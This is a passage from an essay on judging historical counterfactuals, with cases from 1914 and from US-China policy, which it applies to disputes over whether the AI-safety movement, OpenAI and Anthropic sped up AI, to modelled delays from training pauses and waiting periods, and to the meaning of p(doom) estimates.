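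The Sarajevo claim best meets the minimal-rewrite standard. One of Princip's accomplices had already tried to kill the archduke and his wife that morning and missed. Princip was lamenting the failure when the motorcade took a wrong turn, and the archduke's car stopped right in front of him so that the cars ahead could back up. Levy says that before the event a failed attempt was undoubtedly more likely than a successful one, so the imagined history is in that respect more probable than the real one. The claim that a democratic Soviet Union would have prevented the Cold War does badly, because whatever might have made the country democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could trace the absence of a Cold War to democracy.

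The minimal-rewrite rule is more a guide to which counterfactuals we can assess than to which are true. Max Weber's reason for the rule was that the more we change the circumstances in which people act, the less we can predict what they will do. A far-fetched counterfactual may still be true, as Virmajoki argues, but we are unlikely to have comparable cases to judge it by.

Theory gives the Sarajevo claim less support. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, believed that a continental war was inevitable and that Germany's chances of winning it were falling every year. A common theory is that states in this position fight before they grow weaker. If that is right, Germany would have had a reason to welcome the next crisis too, though the theory doesn't predict how soon that crisis would have come.

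Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a country's leader with attempts that failed, reasoning that whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck. Levy reports that the successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and the failed ones did not. But Franz Ferdinand was the heir to the throne, not the ruler, and an average over many countries is weak evidence about Austria-Hungary in 1914.

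We can test projectability by looking at earlier crises. If it took a shock like the archduke's murder to start a general war, then crises without such a shock should have passed without a general war. They did in 1908–09, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, and in 1912–13, during the Balkan Wars. This supports the claim about 1914. But crises were frequent, which weakens the claim that the archduke's survival would have prevented a general war for good.

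The narrow claim about 1914 therefore meets these standards fairly well, but the broad claim that such a war would never have happened meets them poorly. Specialists still disagree. Levy reports that Lebow thinks the war would almost certainly not have happened without the assassination, while the historian Paul Schroeder thinks that avoiding it would have taken too many changes, all of them too difficult. Both can accept everything that happened in Sarajevo, because they disagree about how much else in Europe would have had to be different to prevent the war.

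### Are the criteria too strict?

Lebow doubts that anyone can meet the criteria about theory and statistics. He writes that after fifty years of intensive research on political behaviour, history and most of the social sciences have no established laws, and political scientists do not even agree on what a cause is. A counterfactual can also fit the statistics and still be only an opinion, because the data may be partisan. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined the data sets that scholars used to test whether military threats deter attacks, and concluded that ideology had decided which cases the compilers included and which they counted as Western successes.

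Lebow also argues that the criteria conflict. Theories of international relations explain events by large structures, such as the number of great powers or whether states are democracies, and changing one of these requires changing a great deal of history. Believable counterfactuals rely on small changes, such as an illness or a wrong turn, but these are random events that no theory of politics covers.

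This second objection works against Elster and others who want to derive the whole counterfactual from a theory. It is weaker against Tetlock and Belkin, whose criterion, as Virmajoki quotes it, applies only to the principles that connect the antecedent to the consequent. We need a theory, or something like one, for what Austria-Hungary would have done next, but not for why the archduke's driver took a wrong turn. The objection that there are no established theories to use is more serious. Tetlock and Belkin partly concede it, calling it "disturbing" that each school of thought can produce counterfactuals to support itself.

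The psychologist Robyn Dawes set a stricter standard. He would accept a counterfactual only if it rests on a body of statistics for which we have reasonable evidence. Levy asks what statistics could show whether Al Gore, as president, would have invaded Iraq in 2003. Frank Harvey studied Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore probably would have invaded. Other scholars contest that conclusion, but they can do so by disputing evidence about Gore and his circumstances. Levy therefore drops the demand for statistics and requires instead that a counterfactual fit the empirical evidence, whatever kind it is.

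Fearon would consider only counterfactuals in which cause and effect are close together in time and space, because small disturbances soon make longer causal chains unpredictable. Lebow finds this too restrictive, and cites Steven Weber's reply that if we understood events well enough to apply the rule, we would no longer need counterfactuals. As a compromise, Levy would allow longer chains as long as we admit that they are much less certain.

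### Lebow's own criteria

Lebow thinks the purpose of a counterfactual determines how strict the rules should be. He distinguishes plausible worlds, which readers can accept as real possibilities, from miracle worlds, which nobody thinks were possible. One example of a miracle world is "If Bosnians had been blue-nosed dolphins, NATO would not have allowed their slaughter." It suggests that NATO was slow to intervene in Bosnia because so many of the victims were Muslims, and it is valuable because it makes people consider that charge. A Cold War without nuclear weapons is also a miracle world, since removing the weapons would require changing a century of science and politics. John Mueller used it to argue that the superpowers would have stayed at peace anyway.

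Lebow offers eight criteria for plausible worlds. He keeps clarity and cotenability. He also keeps minimal rewrite, but thinks that the kind of change matters more than the number of changes, so several small, realistic changes may be better than a single far-fetched one. In place of agreement with established theory, he asks only that writers state the theories and assumptions they rely on. The statistical criterion and projectability disappear from his list, and four others take their place:

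- The changes needed to bring about the antecedent must not undermine it. For Richard Nixon to be president during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, he has to win the 1960 election, and whatever won it for him might also have changed American and Soviet policy.
- A long chain of probable steps is improbable as a whole.
- A change has effects beyond the intended one. A President Nixon might well have bombed the missile sites in Cuba. But he would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and if they had overthrown Castro there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.
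- Later events may return history to its old course. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think that the Spanish Armada could easily have succeeded in 1588, but that England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon under Philip II's less capable successor.

Lebow illustrates the point about long chains with a deliberately fanciful story in which Mozart lives to 65 and invents a style that holds back Romanticism, which restrains nationalism enough to prevent both world wars and the Holocaust. If the story has five steps and each has a 50% probability given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With eight steps, the probability is about 0.4%. But this is the probability of only one route to avoiding the wars, and Europe might have avoided them in many other ways if Mozart had lived longer. Multiplying the probabilities therefore shows that the story is unlikely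 without showing that the wars would still have happened. Lebow adds that the low figure does not make the actual course of events inevitable either.

These criteria are strict enough to rule out bad arguments. In *The Pity of War*, the historian Niall Ferguson claims that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War, because its leaders would have felt safer with a larger army. Ferguson himself says that the necessary spending was "politically impossible" in 1913, which makes the antecedent implausible. He also ignores how France and Russia would likely have responded. If each had expanded its army by half as much, the German generals would have been no better off. Lebow thinks it at least as likely that a larger army would have made German leaders more willing to fight.

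Ferguson proposed that historians should consider only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. Lebow replies that this would exclude every counterfactual about an accident, such as the archduke's car keeping to its route. Levy has a better rule for decisions. Supposing that leaders took an option they had passed over is a small change if they missed it because a message went astray. It is a large change if they thought the option too expensive or politically dangerous, since their reasons would have to change as well.

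Dropping projectability makes false counterfactuals harder to detect. Lebow admits that his criteria can't validate a counterfactual and serve mainly to weed out unclear or incomplete ones. A careful writer with a false theory could satisfy all eight. Projectability gives the sceptic some of what he asked for: possible observations, though from other cases, that would count against the claim. Testing claims this way is slow and inconclusive in practice. As Virmajoki notes, when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in an auxiliary assumption rather than the principle under test. That justifies giving the results less weight, but they are still worth looking for.

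### Experts apply the standards unevenly

Rules help only if people apply them to claims they like as well as to those they dislike. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defense* (1998), Tetlock found that professional observers of world politics tended to reject claims that history nearly went another way when those claims threatened a theory they favoured. For example, someone who believes that nuclear deterrence reliably keeps the peace will be reluctant to accept that the Cuban missile crisis almost ended in war.

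When their own forecasts had failed, however, the experts were glad to accept close calls, because these let them say they had been almost right. Someone who had predicted that Canada would break up could point out that Quebec's separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who preferred definite answers to ambiguity.

Being almost right is sometimes a fair defence of a failed forecast, such as the prediction that Quebec would leave Canada, because the vote was close. But the experts show bias by using it selectively. By the same standard, a forecaster who correctly predicted that Canada would stay together should admit to having been almost wrong.

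Lebow describes a survey of international relations specialists with a similar result. Those most committed to theories such as nuclear deterrence were the most dismissive of plausible-world counterfactuals and the most likely to argue that later events would have put history back on course. Lebow's own last criterion is that writers should consider this possibility, so an expert can follow the rule and still use it to protect a theory from every objection.

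Specialists who are open to alternative histories make a different mistake. Tetlock and Lebow divided foreign policy experts into three groups and asked how inevitable the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis had been. One group simply answered. The second first read about three moments when the crisis might have gone differently. The third also read three arguments that each alternative was plausible. The more detail the experts read, the less inevitable they thought the outcome had been.

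Lebow presents this as a cure for hindsight bias, and it may partly be one. But he also says it works by setting one bias against another, because people overestimate the likelihood of whatever they can picture vividly. In an older experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, some people read invented accounts of what might happen to patients after therapy. They judged those events more likely than people who hadn't read the accounts did, even when the researchers told everyone the accounts were hypothetical. So when experts raise their estimate of the probability of war, we can't tell from the rise whether they have corrected a mistake or made a new one.

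Adding up the probabilities can reveal the second kind of mistake. Suppose an expert gives a peaceful end to the crisis 80% and war 20%. Asked about particular wars, the same expert gives 15% to an invasion of Cuba that stays local, 10% to fighting that spreads to Berlin and 10% to a nuclear exchange. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, yet with the 80% for peace they add up to 115%. At least one of the numbers must be too high, though the total doesn't show which. Tetlock and Lebow reported in 2001 that experts who had worked through the alternatives in detail gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

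The wording of a question produced a similar contradiction. Tetlock and Lebow asked the experts when some peaceful end to the crisis became inevitable and when every more violent outcome became impossible. These are logically the same moment, but the experts saw substantially more room for a different outcome when asked about violent outcomes, even though the two questions came almost side by side. An expert who says that peace was certain by Saturday but that war was still possible on Sunday has contradicted himself, and we can tell this without knowing how close the war really was.

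### A trial on American policy towards China

In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) tried to make such arguments more rigorous by quantifying them. American experts blame the decline in relations with China on various past decisions, and each school of thought blames a different set. The researchers interviewed 15 experts, read the work of many more, and sorted their views into four schools based on how aggressive the experts thought China's intentions were and how strong they thought its capabilities were.

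They then estimated the probability that each school would give to five possible futures: China lashes out militarily within ten years, gains a large technological lead over the United States, matches its military strength, suffers unexpected economic trouble, or cooperates with the United States to the benefit of both. The estimates differed a good deal between schools. For military parity, one school's was 70% and another's was 10%.

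Next came four altered pasts, all of which the experts had raised themselves:

- The United States presses Taiwan more consistently to prepare its defences.
- It takes a harder line when China and the Philippines dispute the Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea.
- It stays in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the trade agreement that it left in 2017.
- It does not invade Afghanistan and Iraq after the attacks of September 2001.

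For each altered past, the researchers estimated how each school would revise its view of China's present intentions and capabilities, and calculated what that implied for the five futures. This turned 20 original forecasts into 80 new ones. Almost all the changes were within the original forecasts' margin of error, and no future went from well above 50% to well below it. The researchers estimated that the school that most wanted Taiwan to spend more on defence would put the chance of China lashing out at 39% given actual history, and at 32% if Taiwan had spent more. Without the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan fell by only three percentage points. The researchers suggest that many supposed turning points were not turning points.

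Scoblic and colleagues call their method a "silver standard". It measures how much a change in the past would alter what analysts believe about the present and future. A gold standard would compare a counterfactual with what would really have happened, which is possible only in simulated histories that researchers can rerun. The silver standard can expose inconsistencies, such as when an expert calls a decision a historic blunder but would make much the same forecasts had it not been made. That expert has to revise either the forecasts or the criticism.

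It can't show that the decision made no difference. The experts may all be wrong about China, and they did not supply the numbers themselves. The researchers inferred them from interviews and writings, and accept that they may have misread phrases such as "take seriously the possibility". They propose to work more closely with members of each school in future, which would describe the schools' beliefs more accurately but not test whether those beliefs are true.

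The design may also have made the effects look small. In the model as described, a change in the past affects the forecasts only by changing the analysts' view of China's intentions and capabilities. But stronger Taiwanese defences are supposed to work mainly by making an invasion harder, so China could be just as ambitious and well armed and still decide not to attack. The model may therefore leave out the main reason for wanting Taiwan to spend the money.

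A fall from 39% to 32% is not obviously small either, since it removes about 18% of the estimated risk. That 18% is the fraction f in the earlier calculation of whether slowing down AI is worthwhile. If the estimate were sound, a policy that prevented nearly one in five wars between China and its neighbours could be very valuable, even though war was less likely than not with or without it.

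## Claims about what would have happened in AI development

The counterfactuals in the trial on China changed particular decisions, such as whether to leave a trade agreement. Arguments about the history of AI often start from a larger change, such as the absence of a company or intellectual movement, and follow the consequences over many years. By historians' standards, such claims are less credible from the outset.

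### Did people worried about AI speed it up?

People worried about AI risk helped found three of the leading AI companies. Shane Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines before he and two others founded DeepMind in London in 2010. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what would happen if Google, which had bought DeepMind, controlled advanced AI alone. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first.

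Some members of the same movement now think it brought the danger closer. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to warn of an AI catastrophe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

The claim is that AGI would come some years later without the movement. In 2023, members of the movement suggested figures from six months to more than ten years. One put the delay at around five years on average. Another thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that it was more than ten. A third was surprised by a figure as low as five, having assumed that people meant 10 to 40 years.

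We can't assess any of these numbers without knowing what "without the movement" means. It could mean that:

- nobody ever wrote about the risks of AI;
- people wrote about the risks but never founded, funded or joined AI companies;
- the researchers who later founded Anthropic refused to build larger language models while they were at OpenAI; or
- they built those models but never left to start Anthropic.

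Amodei defends Anthropic by comparing our world with one where the company doesn't exist. In that world, its founders would probably still have worked on AI, perhaps at OpenAI. Their work before they left OpenAI is therefore poor evidence about what founding Anthropic changed, but the best-documented charge against them concerns that work.

Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, some colleagues wanted to increase the size of the models gradually, but he insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. An enlarged GPT-2 had already helped to persuade Bill Gates, the last senior figure at Microsoft to resist investing in OpenAI. In January 2020, Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic published scaling laws, formulas for how a language model improves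 as it gets more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Their critics say this showed competitors how to catch up. One critic guesses that ChatGPT or a similar product arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed.

At least for the early 2020s, Hao's reporting counts against the usual defence that someone else would have scaled up language models anyway. DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, but the leaders of Google and Meta held back. Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but he made no progress until ChatGPT alarmed the company in late 2022. Chinese investors also held back until ChatGPT came out.

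Other facts support the defence. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design that all these models use, and in 2019 Google trained a language model with 11 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. So OpenAI was not the only company making models bigger, though GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was about ten times the size of Microsoft's.

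The Google and Microsoft models came after GPT-2, and Dean's proposal came after GPT-3, so these efforts might not have happened without OpenAI's models. The record makes it likely that OpenAI made chatbots arrive earlier, but it doesn't show by how many years.

### An earlier start and an earlier finish

Getting chatbots some years earlier does not necessarily mean getting AGI earlier by the same number of years. One participant in the 2023 discussion argued that even if the movement had given AI research a ten-year head start, a world without the movement would reach AGI less than four years after ours, because the video game industry and others would still have paid for better chips, which later researchers would have used.

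If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it doubles five times in a decade, so a training run that costs $10 million at the start costs about $310,000 at the end. Many more people can then afford to try it, and they can repeat in a few years work that took the pioneers ten years.

This argument works only if progress depends mainly on computing power. If it depends on a series of ideas, each requiring the one before, researchers who start ten years later may finish nearly ten years later. Historians of AI could check which advances became possible only because of earlier ones, and which worked as soon as someone had enough chips. The argument also assumes that chips would have improved almost as fast without the money AI companies spent on them. That is plausible for the 2010s, but much less so for the years since ChatGPT.

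One imagined history takes the idea of a late start further. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Altman or to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never worry about AI, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Cloud-computing companies sell language models as dull office software. The public notices them only in 2025, and very large investments don't begin until 2027. AI arrives later than in our world but with less warning, because by 2027 chips are good enough for very fast progress and hardly anyone is looking for danger.

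The story's author admits that it is not evidence. It does badly as a minimal rewrite of history, because it removes Hinton's and Russell's worries along with Yudkowsky's. It also relies on an event that has little to do with the safety movement. In the story, the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms during the pandemic, so chips are plentiful when AI companies want them. Without that licensing, the late starters would catch up more slowly.

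One useful point in the story is that a later date for AGI does not necessarily give people more time to prepare. A movement could bring AGI forward by three years and still lengthen the period in which people take the danger seriously.

People who agreed on the number of years could still disagree about whether the movement did harm. The participant who expected a gap of under four years found it hard to call the exchange bad, because it had produced several leading laboratories that at least professed to care about safety. Another doubted that five more years would have been worth losing everything the movement had written about the problem.

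Amodei also claims that Anthropic makes its rivals behave better. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes this but worries that candidates may praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of its importance. He also notes that OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising outside evaluators the same access as employees, although neither company has fully delivered it. This is weak evidence for Amodei's claim, because we don't know whether OpenAI would have made the promise anyway.

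### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Developers often defend building a dangerous system by saying that someone else would build it if they did not. This is a claim about replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the same thing. If a competitor would have built much the same system at about the same time (full replacement), holding back achieves nothing. If the competitor would have needed longer (delayed replacement), holding back gains the extra time. If the competitor would also have been less careful, holding back could do harm.

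The history of invention gives full replacement some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. But such a list leaves out anything only one person came up with, so it can't be used to work out how often a replacement was available. Many of the independent discoveries on it were also made years apart, while arguments about AI are often over a difference of months.

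The atomic bomb fits delayed replacement better. Many of the scientists who pressed the American government to build one feared that Germany would get there first, but by 1942 Germany had given up hope of making a bomb in time for the war. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, but it copied an American design that spies had supplied. Without the American project, the Soviet bomb would presumably have taken longer.

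Chinese AI developers also benefit from American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without the advantages of following closely. They train their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. Spies may also steal secrets.

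If these estimates are right, it is a mistake to say that China would have matched today's best American models within seven months whatever American companies had done. A good part of China's progress came from following American companies, so we can't assume it would have come as far if the American industry had been much slower. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies delaying each model's release by an extra six months. Chinese companies would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Restricting the computing power that American companies use for research would reduce their lead, but probably not eliminate it.

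There is also evidence that people sometimes hold back from developing a technology. Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), lists technologies that people have barely pursued despite their apparent value, including human cloning and the genetic modification of people. Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that such restraint is more common than most people assume. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, nobody rushed to compete with him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, and no rival country used the delay to race ahead. The experiments resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in California the next year.

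These cases refute the claim that someone will always build whatever is possible. They are weaker evidence about AI, because cloning babies would not have earned anyone tens of billions of dollars a year. Lists of restraint also have the opposite fault to lists of simultaneous inventions, since some of the technologies on them may have gone unbuilt because they were unattractive or too difficult. Neither kind of list gives a base rate, the share of similar cases in which a replacement appeared.

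### One company or all of them

The replaceability argument is strongest when applied to a single American company. If such companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, a system that Anthropic declined to build would probably come from OpenAI or Google before long. But it doesn't follow that the system would appear if they all declined. "If Anthropic hadn't built it, OpenAI would have" and "if OpenAI hadn't built it, Anthropic would have" can both be true while "if neither had built it, someone else would have" is false. A company may therefore use the argument to justify its own decision to continue, but not to show that a law binding every company would be useless.

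The argument can also become true because companies believe it. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and take its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. If every company has such a policy, each can correctly predict that the others will not hold back, partly because they all predict it. Their behavior under present rules is therefore little evidence of what they would do if they could rely on each other to stop.

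People who work at a company they consider safer than its rivals usually rely on the claim that someone less careful would take their place. For example, in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley supposes that Anthropic thinks things have about an 80% chance of going right if it builds powerful AI quickly, and only about 60% if another company in the race does. He says that stopping alone would then be a bad bet.

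This depends on how likely a replacement is. Call that probability r, and suppose, to complete the example, that things have a 95% chance of going right if nobody takes Anthropic's place. Stopping then gives a chance of

0.60 × r + 0.95 × (1 − r)

which is greater than 80% whenever r is below about 0.43. RogerDearnaley would presumably put r far above that, and for a single company he may be right. For an agreement among all the American companies, r could be much lower.

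A bigger problem with the comparison is that Anthropic's decision to continue does not stop OpenAI from building. If both build powerful AI, the world faces the risks from both, but the 80% figure rests on the assumption that only the safer company's conduct matters. To justify continuing, Anthropic has to make other companies more careful, or reach some decisive point before them and use its position well. It also has to weigh those benefits against Amodei's own concession that being ahead speeds up everyone else.

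### Six weeks or three days

For Anthropic's late training run, the six weeks that Amodei calls substantial are 14 to 21 times as long as the two to three days that Lifland estimates. The gap is this large even though the case looks easier, since it concerns one recent decision with a known date.

Amodei is describing how much of its lead Anthropic puts at risk, while Lifland is estimating how much later dangerous AI arrives. Amodei therefore compares the six weeks with the distance between competitors, including Chinese ones, which he thinks are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If every company delayed for six weeks, none would lose any of its lead, but dangerous AI might come later. If only Anthropic delayed, and another company was about to overtake it anyway, Anthropic would fall further behind and dangerous AI would arrive at almost the same time.

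Suppose Anthropic is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival. If its next model comes out 42 days late, its lead in released models temporarily falls to 48 days. If it then makes up nearly all of the lost time and reaches dangerous capabilities only two or three days late, its lead at that point is still 87 or 88 days. On Lifland's estimate, Anthropic has therefore lost much less of its long-run lead than "six weeks" suggests.

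The estimate comes from a model that simulates how AI research speeds up as AI systems do more of it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes how the group uses the model to study slowdowns. The group first forecasts progress without restrictions, using the median assumptions of Lifland or his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. It then changes an input, such as how much computing power goes into making models more capable or which AI systems researchers may use, and sees how much later certain milestones arrive. In one scenario, companies must use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. The group adds the equivalent of another 5% because safety research also leads to discoveries that make models more capable.

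The late run has so little effect because it can use whatever the company has learned in the meantime. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make a similar point about a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to limit how good pretrained models may become. They think post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback, may already be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. A company that keeps improving its methods without using them in a large run can also catch up quickly once it is free to use them.

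Two to three days out of 42 is 5–7%, so the model implies that Anthropic makes up well over 90% of the delay by the time dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei seems to expect it to make up less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports a note to his essay in which he says that smaller-scale research has continued and will offset some of the delay, but by no means all. This is consistent with the model's result if he means the delay to the next AI model, but not if he means the delay to dangerous capabilities. In that case, the factual disagreement is over how much of Anthropic's progress has to wait for a new pretraining run.

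Lifland's figure may also leave out the effect of staff moves at Anthropic. According to UA.News, the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If these people would otherwise have made its models more capable, moving them slows the research that was supposed to make up for the late run.

### Why waiting periods do more

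Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable, and Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much these rules would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, whereas Lifland estimated the delay to earlier milestones.

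| Change | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI automates all AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | AI automates all AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
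| 60-to-90-day wait | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A 14-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 14 days because it applies to every new model. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that better AI doubles the speed of research every four months. A two-month-old model then gives about 71% of the speed of the newest one, so work that would take 100 days with the newest model takes about 141. Researchers lose time this way for as long as the rule lasts, rather than once, as they would with a single late training run. The loss is still limited because they can keep using a slightly worse model.

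A waiting period therefore has more effect if AI is greatly speeding up research. AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, since those are the cases it considers most dangerous, while people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to impose little burden. Anyone who rejects the group's view of how fast research will accelerate should also reject the numbers in the table. Lifland's figures closely match those of Gould and Bostock, but the match isn't independent support because both sets of figures come from the same model.

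Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. A loosely applied rule would achieve less than the table shows.

Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In the model, a 60-day wait gains about four months. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time. This is a fair criticism if the model is roughly right, but it doesn't settle whether four months would be worth having.

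### Late compared with what?

All these estimates take the planned November start for granted. Archimedes, another commenter responding to StanislavKrym, wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was going to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. In that case the pause would be part of the company's normal cycle and might cause almost no delay. Jacob Young replies that an employee would probably expose such a blatant deception. Internal schedules from before the decision would be much better evidence than either guess.

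Amodei has made a similar claim about Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote in October that the delay had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Here, too, the size of the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic certainly lost four months in which it could have sold Mythos more widely. But if it had released the model in February, competitors could have started learning from it then, and some of the lead would have been lost anyway. If Anthropic's own researchers used Mythos during those months, the company may have given up revenue without falling behind in research. Amodei's claim is most believable if "lead" means the time during which customers could get a better model from Anthropic than from anyone else.

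### Which disagreements are about facts?

How much Chinese companies gain by following American ones is a factual question, even if it is hard to measure, and so is what share of progress has to wait for a new pretraining run. Outsiders can sometimes get the evidence to answer such questions. Anthropic let the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research review its internal data and interview its staff, and the group estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. Researchers with the same access could look up the original training schedule and check whether the next models fall behind the earlier trend, and by how many days.

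A bigger problem in the argument over whether the safety movement sped up AI is that people don't specify what they imagine changing. Someone who says it sped AI up by five years may be imagining a world without OpenAI, while someone who says six months may be imagining a world without Anthropic, so the two may not disagree. Evidence about Google's plans can't help them until they agree on what to remove and whether they are dating the first popular chatbot or AGI. "Someone else will build it" is also unclear when the speaker doesn't say whether one company holds back or all of them do.

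Amodei and thezvi differ mainly over what to compare Anthropic with. Amodei compares it with a world in which the company doesn't exist. Thezvi points out that a company can set an example on safety from second place, and Amodei accepts that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. That suggests comparing the real Anthropic with one that does the same safety work but stays slightly behind. Both could be right, since Anthropic may have made the world safer than it would have been without the company, but less safe than if the company had never tried to lead.

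## Whether a probability of AI catastrophe can be criticised

Someone with access to the right company files could check a good part of the claims about who sped up AI and by how much. There is no file to open for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, concluded in 2024 that governments should not rely on any such number. The probability they have in mind is that of human extinction because of AI, often called "p(doom)". Their argument has five steps:

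1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, by deriving it from a trusted theory, or by asking for trust in their own judgement.
2. No past cases are similar enough to human extinction from AI.
3. No theory yields the probability.
4. Nobody can show skill at judging events so rare and so distant.
5. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a number without any of these supports does not provide one.

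People who criticise a p(doom) may mean that the number is meaningless, that the evidence for it is poor, or that it cannot justify coercion, and each charge needs a different answer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their objection is empirical and concerns policy. They do not call the numbers meaningless, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who had already defended giving probabilities to one-off events. A general defence of such probabilities therefore doesn't answer their objection.

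### Is the number meaningless?

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander argues that if experts can sensibly say people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050, we can ask how unlikely. Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, and percentages distinguish these cases better than adverbs do. He also points to Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters. If they give the impeachment of a president a 17% chance, an oil trader who relies on their numbers will do better over the long run than one who picks numbers at random. Alexander sees no reason not to call a number a probability if it behaves like one in every way.

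A p(doom) has meaning because it can contradict the forecaster's other probabilities. A critic can check for such contradictions even though the trader's advantage shows up only over many questions and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Suppose a forecaster gives human extinction from AI a chance of one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. They add that after such an attack they would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, because the chance of the attack followed by extinction would be 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the chance they gave to extinction by any route.

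People interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times the level they would call optimistic. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

The number is also often unclear, because forecasters don't say which policies they assume. A commenter under the essay gives the example of asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened us, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be about zero, but we would still need to deflect them. Similarly, one forecaster might put AI extinction at 2% because they expect governments to step in, and another at 20% because they don't, although both agree about what AI would do if governments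 left it alone. The commenter thinks this makes such probabilities useless. Companies work on controlling their AI systems anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so nobody can describe a baseline without safety work. But a forecaster can describe a future with today's laws and today's spending on safety, and estimate the probability of catastrophe under those conditions.

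### Which past cases count?

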